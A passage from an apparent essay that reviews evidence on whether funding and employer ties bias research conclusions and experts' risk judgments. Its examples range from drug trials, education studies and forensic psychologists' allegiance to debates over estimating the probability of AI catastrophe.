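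Two findings suggest that authorities don't simply pay for praise. The average score for Bulgaria's 25 evaluations was negative, so authorities don't always get favorable evaluations. Countries with the worst evaluations were also no less likely to receive money in the next budget period, which gives an authority less reason to insist on a good one. Evaluators complained that their work had little influence on decisions. Some of the optimism may come from evaluators who treat the report as a formality without being pressured.

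The study also has a sponsor, the German finance ministry. Germany pays more into the EU budget than it receives, so the ministry has some reason to welcome doubts about whether the money is well spent. By the standard the study applies to others, this is a reason to look closely at its methods, which it describes in detail.

### Developers of school programmes

Many American schools choose reading and mathematics programmes based on published trials, partly because federal law encourages them to. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues used the What Works Clearinghouse, a government archive of education research, to test whether trials report better results when a programme's developer runs or commissions them. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes a 2019 draft of the study, which covered 96 independent trials and 73 linked to the programme's developer. A trial counted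 as linked if the programme's inventors, distributors or their employees took part in it, or if the developer paid an outside researcher.

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers' trials found average benefits 1.7 times as large as independent trials of the same programme did. The gap looks at least as large as the one in Oostrom's comparison of psychiatric drugs, and in both cases the quality of the product can't explain it.

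Wolf's team found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished. A government or foundation that pays for a trial usually expects a report whatever the outcome, whereas a developer can call a failed trial a "pilot" and not publish it. Developers also sometimes exclude pupils after a trial has begun. In one example from The Hechinger Report, struggling pupils who did not finish a reading programme were dropped from the group that received it, while weak readers stayed in the comparison group.

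Developers often write their own tests as well. Cheung and Slavin examined 645 education studies and found effects about twice as large on experimenter-made tests as on independent ones, according to Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). A developer can reasonably say that a purpose-built test measures what the programme teaches, but a school that wants better readers needs to know whether the gain also appears on an ordinary reading test.

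Better delivery could explain part of the gap. A programme's designers know how to train teachers in it and can spot when a class is using it badly, so pupils in their trials may really learn more. The developer's figure would then be correct for a programme run by experts, and the independent figure would be a better guide for an ordinary school.

Many developers sell the programmes they test, so this case also involves commercial interest, and it shows how hard it is to separate profit from belief. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there was probably some fraud, but that developers mostly "are proud of their products" and want a study that shows them at their best. An inventor who earned nothing from a programme might feel the same. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers would need to compare developers who profit from sales with developers who give their programmes away. White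 hat bias in nutrition research is better evidence of the effect of belief, though not of a sponsor's influence.

### Energy companies and university centres

University energy centres in some ways resemble AI-safety institutes more closely than any of the cases above. They sell nothing, but some of their donors have a large stake in what they say. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (2022), Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp used software to score the tone of more than a million sentences from the centres' reports, and compared centres by their dependence on fossil-fuel money. The sample covered 26 centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. Centres with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably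 about natural gas than about renewable energy, and centres less dependent on such funding did the reverse.

One of the centres labelled as fossil-funded is Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, where Jason Bordoff works. He and a Columbia colleague, Geoffrey Heal, criticised the study in detail in *Comments on Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025). They object first that the software, VADER, scores the general mood of a sentence that mentions gas and not its attitude to gas, so a sentence celebrating the end of natural gas would count as favourable to it. About a third of the extracts from the centre's reports were not sentences, and the second-highest score went to a jumble of references. VADER rated 68% of the centre's 1,556 extracts about gas as positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in the same extracts, it rated 24% as positive and 65%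 as neutral.

VADER is a bad tool for this job. But random errors would obscure a difference between centres and would not normally create one. Bordoff and Heal report new scores only for their own centre, so we can't tell whether the gap would disappear if the others were rescored too.

Their objection to the comparison group is more serious. The Columbia centre writes about energy markets and geopolitics, including Russia's cuts in gas supplies to Europe. Many of the other centres focus on climate change, and a second comparison group included the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning charity. A report on gas prices will describe gas differently from a report on emissions, whoever funds them. The results for oil also fit badly with the idea that donors buy a favourable tone. Most of the oil and gas companies funding these centres earn far more from oil than from gas, yet the centres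 less dependent on their money wrote more favourably about oil.

Bordoff and Heal (2025) point out in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* that Almond's team acknowledged having no causal evidence. The team's study is best read as showing that the two kinds of centre write differently about gas, possibly because they study different things.

*Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) says that donations to the Columbia centre are mostly general gifts, which it can spend as it chooses. That makes it harder for a donor to steer a particular report, but the centre still has an interest in receiving another gift next year, which is the institutional equivalent of a researcher's career interest. A foundation grantee with unrestricted funding is in the same position.

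### Technology companies and the choice of topic

Funding can also affect which questions researchers study. The clearest recent evidence concerns social media, where the companies with a stake in the answers also control much of the data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or co-written papers with their staff. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the journal's disclosure window, which ranged from three to five years.

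They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned any link to industry. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Past collaboration was the most common kind, ahead of funding, so the 49% is not a count of papers that companies paid for. But public records also miss a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman's team checked the CVs of journal editors, they found that public records could have revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

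The ties were concentrated among a small group of researchers. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one. Bak-Coleman's team added up each author's years of funding or collaboration, counting each company separately, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. The same people also help decide what gets published, and an editor with a disclosable tie handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. The study doesn't establish whether companies seek out prominent researchers or whether working with a company helps make researchers prominent by giving them access to data and experiments that outsiders can't get.

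Bak-Coleman's team sorted the papers into topics by their shared references. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The misinformation group also had nearly twice as many papers as the platform group. Much of that misinformation research tests how individuals respond to false headlines, which draws attention to users more than to the design of the product. Companies might have changed what researchers chose to study, or supported people who already preferred these topics.

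This is evidence of influence on what gets studied, not on what researchers conclude. Bak-Coleman's team did not test whether papers with ties reached more favorable conclusions about social media than independent papers on the same topic. An experiment on why people share false headlines can be correct without showing whether a platform's algorithm spreads them. A funder could skew AI research in the same way by paying for many studies of how AI might escape human control and few of how institutions might contain it. Even if each study were sound, someone who read them all might overestimate the danger.

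The evidence of influence on conclusions is limited to examples. In their 2025 paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast the statistical standards in two studies involving Meta. An internal study of well-being treated a benefit as significant if a result that large had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. A collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter rule, which corrected for the number of outcomes tested. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The probability of such a result arising by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, and the study treated the result as not significant. Under the internal study's 10% threshold, it would have counted as significant. But correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and two studies picked by critics can't show that Meta generally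 sets a higher bar for harms than for benefits.

Direct company funding is less common in technical AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined funding acknowledgements in papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged company money and 51% acknowledged money from public or nonprofit bodies. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures leave out company staff whose papers acknowledge no grant, and they end before the AI boom that followed ChatGPT.

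Company ties seem to be more common in research on AI's effects on society. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study that found 59% of papers on ethical and social questions in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. That figure counts any tie an author has, while the 10% counts only money acknowledged in the paper, so the difference between the two fields is probably smaller than it looks.

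## Does the effect grow when data constrain conclusions less?

The funding effect grows as data constrain conclusions less when funding influences researchers' starting beliefs, but not when it influences the data themselves. The effect here is the gap between sponsored and independent conclusions, given the same sponsor and the same tie to the researcher. Data constrain a conclusion when people who start with different beliefs have to end up close together after seeing them. Estimates of catastrophic risk rest on far less data than drug trials do, so funding may affect them more if it influences starting beliefs. Medical research offers some support for a larger effect where data are weaker, but shows no steady trend from strong data to weak.

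### Starting beliefs and data

Suppose two analysts estimate the yearly chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. The calm analyst starts at 1% and the worried analyst at 10%. Each gives the starting estimate the weight of 100 observations, as if the calm analyst had already watched 100 plants for a year and seen one accident, and the worried analyst had seen ten. They then add the real accidents to the imagined ones and divide by the number of all observations, real and imagined. After 1,000 real observations with 20 accidents, the calm analyst's estimate is (1 + 20) / (100 + 1,000), or 1.9%. The worried analyst's is (10 + 20) / 1,100, or 2.7%.

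| Data | Calm analyst | Worried analyst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 100 observations, 2 accidents | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4 |
| 1,000 observations, 20 accidents | 1.9% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 observations, 200 accidents | 1.99% | 2.08% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 observations, no accidents | 0.09% | 0.91% | 10 |

Suppose the worried analyst would also have started at 1% without a sponsor's money. The money then makes the published estimate ten times as high when there are no data, but only about 40% higher when there are 1,000 observations and 20 accidents.

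The last row is the closest to an AI catastrophe because it describes an event that has never happened. Accident-free years lower both estimates by the same factor, so the worried analyst's estimate stays ten times the calm analyst's no matter how many pass, although the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.8. Even this row may overstate how much AI forecasters can learn from years without an accident, since years in which nobody had built a dangerous AI are weak evidence about the years after somebody does.

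The weight of the starting belief also matters. If both analysts gave theirs the weight of 10,000 observations, the same 1,000 observations and 20 accidents would leave them at 1.1% and 9.3%. Plentiful data don't constrain people who are determined not to change their minds, and a sponsor could encourage that determination without altering anyone's starting estimate.

But a sponsor can also interfere with the data. If the plants' owner withholds the records of 10 of the 20 plants that had accidents, the calm analyst sees 10 accidents in 990 observations and estimates 1.0% instead of 1.9%. The owner couldn't do this if there were no records to withhold, so we can't tell from the arithmetic whether the total effect of funding grows or shrinks as data become scarcer. That depends on how much of the effect works through people's judgment.

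### Results and conclusions in medicine

Data constrain a paper's conclusions less than its results. If money affects judgment, we would expect sponsored authors to draw more favourable conclusions than other authors from similar results.

*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen et al., 2003) checked this in 370 drug trials that Cochrane reviews had pooled. The trial reports recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice in 16% of trials with nonprofit funding, 35% with mixed funding and 51% with for-profit funding. After adjusting for how well the drug had worked, its side effects, the comparison treatment, and the size and quality of the trial, the study found that the odds of a recommendation were still 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding as with nonprofit funding (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4).

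The unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of about 5.5, so the adjustment made hardly any difference. Better drug results therefore do not fully explain why company-funded authors were more enthusiastic. The data still had some influence on their conclusions, since the treatment effect also predicted whether they recommended the drug. A recommendation can also depend on factors the adjustment did not cover, such as a drug's price or doctors' experience with the older treatment.

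*Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007) examined 124 meta-analyses that pooled trials of blood-pressure drugs. Of the 49 with financial ties to a single drug company, 27 (55%) had results that favoured the drug, but 45 (92%) had conclusions that did. At least 18 therefore reached a favourable conclusion without a favourable result. Ties to one company were associated with favourable conclusions (odds ratio 5.11, interval 1.54 to 16.92, after adjustment for quality) but not with favourable results. In meta-analyses with nonprofit funding, results and conclusions matched very well.

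The odds ratio makes the difference look bigger than it was. The unadjusted ratio of 4.09 implies that about 73% of the meta-analyses without ties also had favourable conclusions. Those with ties were only about 1.25 times as likely to have them, which is no more than the usual funding effect in drug research.

The coding of conclusions is also open to dispute. Yank coded nearly everything alone and knew which papers had company ties. Bero, who did not know about the ties, coded a sample of 24 papers, and the two agreed less about conclusions than about results. A reader's letter to the journal, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), gives the example of a meta-analysis that Yank's team coded as favouring losartan, apparently the sponsor's drug, although its discussion began by describing the "comparable efficacy" of losartan and three rivals.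 The letter writer's company prepares manuscripts for drug firms, but readers can check the example against the meta-analysis.

That example also points to a weakness in the coding scheme. A company may only want to show that its drug is as good as a rival's. If the trial data show no difference, the scheme counts the result as unfavourable, so a favourable but accurate conclusion looks like spin. Only four of the 49 meta-analyses with ties had conclusions that weren't favourable, so a few coding errors would matter. If five of the 45 favourable conclusions were really neutral, the unadjusted odds ratio would fall from 4.1 to 1.6.

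Other studies show a similar pattern, so the coding is less likely to have produced it. In *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues pooled nine studies covering almost 1,000 systematic reviews, nearly all of them about drugs. Reviews with and without financial conflicts had similar results, but those with conflicts were 1.96 times as likely to have favourable conclusions (interval 1.23 to 3.13). *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that four of the ten industry-supported meta-analyses (40%) recommended the drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, but with so few papers the difference could easily be due to chance.

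This is the best medical evidence for the claim, because the same authors, with the same sponsor, wrote the results and the conclusions. Yet Cochrane's figures for drug and device studies show almost no such difference. One possible explanation is that a trial's sponsor can influence the data and so has less need to influence the wording. Reviews mostly use trials that others have already published, so a review's sponsor can influence little except the interpretation. If that is right, money does affect judgment where data leave room for it, but the total effect need not be larger than where the sponsor controls the data.

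### Guidelines, opinion articles and models

Clinical guidelines, which tell doctors what treatment to offer, leave more to judgment than some other medical documents because they depend on how a panel weighs benefits, harms and patients' preferences. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) cites a 2020 systematic review by Nejstgaard and colleagues, which found that guidelines with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to make favourable recommendations. The confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect. But undisclosed conflicts could be hiding an effect. Lima and colleagues also cite a review in which 32% of guideline authors had financial conflicts that they had not disclosed.

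The dispute over whether rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, causes heart attacks is a closer parallel to the argument about AI because the experts were judging the size of a danger. In *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone* (2010), Wang and colleagues collected 202 articles that cited and commented on at least one of the two main publications in the controversy. Two reviewers, unaware of the authors' finances, sorted the articles by the authors' views of the heart risk.

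Articles that reported no increased risk were 4.69 times as likely to have authors with financial conflicts as articles that reported one (interval 2.84 to 7.72). Among opinion articles alone, the ratio was 6.29 (2.15 to 18.38). Data constrain conclusions less in an opinion article than in a trial report or a guideline, so the claim predicts a higher ratio for opinion articles. But their interval contains the interval for all articles, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

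Wang's team also compared articles from before and after the US Food and Drug Administration warned about the drug's safety. The ratio rose from 3.43 before the warning to 4.95 after it, though these intervals overlap heavily too. If firmer evidence brought commentators together, the ratio should have fallen. Perhaps authors without ties accepted the warning faster, or companies sought out the drug's remaining defenders.

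Cost-effectiveness models depend on assumptions even more than guidelines do. Analysts use them to project a treatment's costs and benefits over patients' lifetimes, and then report the extra cost of each unit of extra health. Xie and Zhou assessed 8,192 such analyses in 2022. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* (2022), an opinion article hostile to this kind of modelling, cites their finding that industry-sponsored analyses more often put the cost below a given limit. Convenient assumptions are one possible explanation. Pricing is another, because a company usually has a say in its drug's price, which is one of the inputs. It can set a price at which the drug really is good value and then pay for an unbiased model that shows this.

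Taken together, these studies don't form a gradient. For conclusions and recommendations, the risk ratio is about 3.2 in Als-Nielsen's trials, 1.96 in Hansen's systematic reviews and 1.26 in guidelines. Guideline panels arguably have the most freedom of the three groups and trial authors the least, so the order is the reverse of the one the claim predicts. The passive-smoking reviews that Barnes and Bero studied, few of them systematic, had a ratio of 7, but tobacco companies also had far more to lose than most drug companies do. (The rosiglitazone figures don't belong in this list, because they compare how often people on each side had ties, and not how often people with ties took each side.)

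The reversed order is only weak evidence against the claim, because different people write trials, reviews and guidelines. A guideline panel can outvote or exclude a member with a conflict, whereas a company may employ several authors of its own trial. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to vary the strength of the data while keeping the authors, sponsor and question the same, and none of these studies did that.

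### When the number is only a judgment

For AI, some critics argue that there are no useful data at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that each fails for human extinction caused by AI.

- **Past events.** With no past AI catastrophes to count, people have tried to use animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as precedents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
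- **Theory.** Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them work out how often large ones should occur. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no such theory exists.
- **Personal judgment.** Forecasters can point to a good record, but it comes from questions very unlike this one.

They also give a mathematical reason why track records can't help. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event with one who gives the same figures but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another, because low probabilities make up a small share of the forecasts and exaggerating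 them barely worsens the score each time.

This result applies equally to exaggeration caused by funding. If a funder's grantees came to treat 1% as the lowest respectable answer, they could overstate every remote danger and still have excellent forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor consider only reasons why forecasts might be too high, and they argue that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. But if an AI company preferred an estimate of 0.01%, data couldn't contradict that estimate either, because there are no data on AI catastrophes.

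If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, evidence would do almost nothing to limit a sponsor's influence on these estimates. That doesn't mean the influence exists, since a poorly grounded guess can still be independent of the sponsor. The two cite a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022 in which the high end of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the low end of the professional forecasters'. Where honest opinions differ that much, funding could triple the typical estimate without anyone being able to tell.

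The same tournament gives a reason to doubt that money easily changes individual minds. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but "few minds were changed". Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the beliefs people arrived with. If months of paid argument barely change those beliefs, a grant may not change them much either, although a career in the field lasts longer than a tournament and may change them gradually.

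Defenders of these estimates reply that decisions need some number anyway. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends assigning probabilities to events that can't be repeated, including the destruction of humanity by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him on the principle, and object only to using such poorly supported numbers in policy. But a government that does nothing about a risk acts as if the risk were small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. They also call a 15% chance of doom about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which puts their threshold for optimism at about 0.015%. Any influence of money on such estimates is harder to detect when people leave them unstated.

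In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) makes the legal version of this reply, pointing out that governments have long regulated climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures. Tokson also argues that the AI estimates have some basis in evidence. An analyst can separately estimate the chance that someone builds AI far more capable than people, that it pursues goals harmful to humans, and that it then causes extinction, and multiply the three. AI's progress in games and tests is evidence about capability, misbehaving AI systems are evidence about goals, and species humans have wiped out are evidence about extinction.

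These precedents give critics something more specific to argue with than a bare percentage. But they constrain the answer only loosely, and multiplying the probabilities of several steps compounds small biases. Chances of 50%, 20% and 10% multiply to 1%. If a sponsor's influence raised each by half, to 75%, 30% and 15%, the result would be 3.4%, although no single step would look outrageous. Tokson also relies on a survey of AI experts, which can't reassure anyone who suspects that money has shifted the experts' opinions.

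How much a sponsor gains from shifting a risk estimate depends on how governments use it. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a tenfold higher probability justifies about ten times as much spending to remove the risk, so any increase helps people who want more spending. When a new technology carries a real risk of catastrophe, Tokson prefers maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule, raising an estimate from 5% to 20% may change nothing, but changing officials' minds about whether the risk is real or remote could change the whole policy.

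Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Their rule would give sponsors the least reason to influence the risk estimate, but it also excludes any measure that is justified only if the risk is high. An AI company would probably prefer their rule, and a foundation worried about extinction would probably prefer Tokson's, so sponsors have an interest in the choice of rule as well as in the estimate.

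## Do paid or affiliated experts judge risks differently?

In a randomized experiment, forensic psychologists who believed the prosecution had hired them gave the same sex offenders higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had. This is the closest evidence we have on p(doom), because it concerns experts' judgments of risk rather than the conclusions of published papers. In surveys, the risk judgments of toxicologists and nuclear-power experts also differ by employer, but the causes are much less clear. The nuclear experts even differed in the opposite direction from what their industry's interest would suggest.

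### An experiment with hired psychologists

Some American states can confine sex offenders in mental hospitals after their prison sentences if they seem likely to reoffend. Each side in such a case often hires its own psychologist, and both psychologists may score the offender on the same standard instruments. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports that in 23 Texas trials, the prosecution's experts gave much higher scores than the defence's experts. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to help them, so the gap could come from which experts they chose rather than from a shift in anyone's judgment.

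In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues recruited the experts themselves, so lawyers could not choose them. They emailed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists an offer of free training in exchange for returning a few weeks later to score case files for an out-of-state justice agency at $100 a file. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states accepted and 108 came back.

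The two days of training were real and covered two widely used instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has a maximum score of 40 and requires the scorer to judge such things as whether the offender is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R has a maximum score of 12 and is based mostly on facts, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions.

When the experts returned, each spent about 15 minutes with a retired lawyer. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. He told the other half that he worked for the defence and that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He hinted to both groups that more paid work might follow.

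The experts all got the same files, three or four each, but thought they were each scoring part of a large batch of offenders. The files contained real court and prison records and an invented interview transcript. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* says the experts received $400 for taking part. Murrie's team discarded the scores of four experts who guessed that the job was fake. The final comparison was between 50 experts on the prosecution side and 49 on the defence side.

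The study reports the gap between the sides as a standardised difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a standardised difference of 0.85 means that the average prosecution-side score is higher than about 80% of defence-side scores, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

| Instrument and case | Standardised difference | Defence-side scores below the prosecution-side average |
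|---|---|---|
| PCL-R, largest difference | 0.85 | 80% |
| PCL-R, smallest significant difference | 0.55 | 71% |
| Static-99R, largest difference | 0.42 | 66% |
| Static-99R, smallest difference | 0.14 | 56% |

*Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports an average gap of about three points on the PCL-R. The gap was clear in three of the four cases; the fourth offender scored so low on psychopathy that there was little room for one. On the Static-99R, the difference was statistically significant in only one case.

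The effect was therefore larger on the instrument that leaves more to judgment. Unlike in the medical studies of trials, reviews and guidelines, the experts, files and clients were the same for both instruments. The two instruments measure different things, so the test is imperfect, but it is the best evidence so far that a client's influence grows when rules constrain a judgment less.

The experts also disagreed a great deal within each side, and an offender's score depended more on which expert scored him than on which side had hired the expert. For one offender, PCL-R scores ranged from about 12 to 35 on the prosecution side and from about 17 to 34 on the defence side.

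This disagreement makes one of the study's most striking figures less impressive. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Marcus Boccaccini, one of the researchers, told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. That benchmark assumes experts agree as closely as they do in research settings, where two scores for the same person usually differ by two points or less.

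These experts agreed much less closely than that, even with others on their own side. Given an average gap of three points and a standardised difference of about 0.7, about 16% of pairs would show such a large gap with no allegiance effect, and about 31% with one. So the effect probably doubled the number of large gaps rather than increasing it tenfold, though a doubling is still a serious problem for a court.

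### What random assignment rules out

The experts were randomly assigned to sides, so the gap in scores can't be due to lawyers picking sympathetic experts or experts picking sympathetic clients. The two groups also had similar attitudes to the confinement laws, and differences in experience or specialty did not explain the gap.

Selection still happens in real cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. The 18 supported the death penalty less than those who would work for anyone.

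The standardised difference in the Texas trials was 1.03, larger than any in the experiment. Selection could explain the excess, but real experts may also spend weeks in contact with the lawyers and gather their own information. Either could widen the gap even if experts were randomly assigned to sides.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of money, because both groups received the same pay. The groups differed in their client and in what the lawyer told them. The experts may have wanted more work from their client, felt part of a team, or absorbed the lawyer's description of the offenders. If the description caused most of the difference between the groups, an unpaid volunteer who heard it might have been swayed just as much.

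There was also no group working for a neutral client, so we can't tell from the scores whether the prosecution's experts raised their scores, the defence's lowered theirs, or both. In a study of 261 Canadian sentencing decisions, which Short describes, Adams and Jung scored the offenders themselves and compared their scores with the hired experts'. The prosecution's experts tended to score higher than the researchers did, but there were too few defence experts for a firm conclusion about them.

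### Experts' belief in their own immunity

Murrie's team later surveyed the participants. All agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most considered themselves relatively free of it, according to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. They thought the problem was worst among people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. They still believed in their own objectivity even after the researchers sent them their scores to compare with other people's.

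The researchers looked for traits that would predict who was swayed and found none. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic evaluators in other surveys have suggested willpower and introspection as remedies for bias. Introspection is unlikely to help people who can't tell that their judgment has shifted.

If AI researchers are like these psychologists, a sincere statement that a grant or salary hasn't affected someone's p(doom) is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Such a statement isn't evidence of bias either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert in the study showed biased scoring, so some of the psychologists who thought they were objective were presumably right.

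### Later experiments

Later experiments have usually found an allegiance effect, but not always. Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues, in *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions*, gave participants a file on a case of alleged sexual abuse, with a letter from either the defence or the prosecution. In all three of their experiments, people with the defence's letter found the allegations less reliable. *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (2023) puts the standardised difference at 0.47. That study used the same case file with 205 law and criminology students and did not reproduce the effect.

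Two experiments with better-informed participants suggest that having a client has more effect on which evidence people emphasise than on their overall ratings. In the first, McAuliff and Arter asked 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl, which was either sound or full of leading questions. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises the results, but its title reverses the main finding. The specialists planned to stress points that suited their own side only when the interview was sound. Their ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality did not depend significantly on who had hired them.

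The second experiment is the closest to estimating p(doom), because participants had to give a probability. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports an experiment with 159 psychologists and students in Germany who knew how to assess the credibility of a witness. Each received a request from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. They all read the same ambiguous case and rated how likely the allegation of abuse was to be true, from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 20 for people working for the defence, 27 for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for the court.

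These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Otzipka and Volbert had originally planned for 206 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. If the gap is real, it isn't trivial, because the odds at 27% are about 1.5 times the odds at 20%. It would also come only from the defence side, since people working for the victim's lawyer gave about the same ratings as those working for the court.

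The client did significantly affect which evidence the participants called most important. Those working for the defence listed more points against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer did. Otzipka and Volbert suggest that the numerical ratings varied less because German assessors learn to rule out every other explanation before they call a statement credible. Such training would lower the ratings whoever the client was. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such agreed starting point.

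Researchers have found it hard to remove the effect. In Sauerland's experiments, telling people to look for evidence on both sides did not help. Short explained an expert witness's duty of impartiality to some participants and found no improvement, but that experiment had only 38 people. *Testing the waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021) examined "hot tubbing", in which opposing experts testify together. Hot tubbing did not reduce allegiance, and the bias did not fade as the experts worked on the case.

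### Toxicologists and their employers

Most experts on catastrophic risk have an employer rather than a client in a lawsuit, and in that respect surveys of toxicologists are a closer match. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey the three published in 1992, when Neil's surname was Kraus. Among the 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology who took part, those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

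In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated much of the survey in Canada in 1993 and compared the two countries' answers to one question. The toxicologists had to say whether one can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if there is evidence that it causes cancer in animals. The Canadian survey also included a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

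| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans, United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans, Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Animals' reactions reliably predict humans', Canada | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |

Industry toxicologists trusted animal studies about as much as toxicologists in universities and government did, except when a study found cancer. In Canada, a finding of cancer lowered the share who trusted the studies by 26 percentage points in industry, 13 in universities and 12 in government. In the United States, industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than the others in animal tests generally. This pattern is what we would expect if chemical companies' interests influenced their scientists' judgment, and a general distrust of animal research can't explain it.

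Knowledge could also explain the difference. The Canadian industry toxicologists had more experience of product testing and of working with human subjects, so they may have known of more chemicals that cause tumours in rats but don't harm people. The university toxicologists worked more with animals and had less experience of assessing risk. Selection is a third possibility, because a toxicologist who regards most chemicals as dangerous may not want to work for a company that makes them. Slovic and colleagues say their data can't separate these causes.

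The Canadian result is also statistically weak. Only 31% of the society's members replied, and the groups compared had 37 to 60 people each. The 16-point gap between industry and universities could arise by chance in groups that small. The American survey found a larger gap in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

These scientists could easily disagree even about the same data. Slovic's team showed the Canadians a table of results from four animal studies of one chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight of them matched the official panel's verdict on all four. Besides differing by employer, risk ratings varied with political and social attitudes, and women tended to rate hazards higher than men did.

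### Industry experts who expected higher costs

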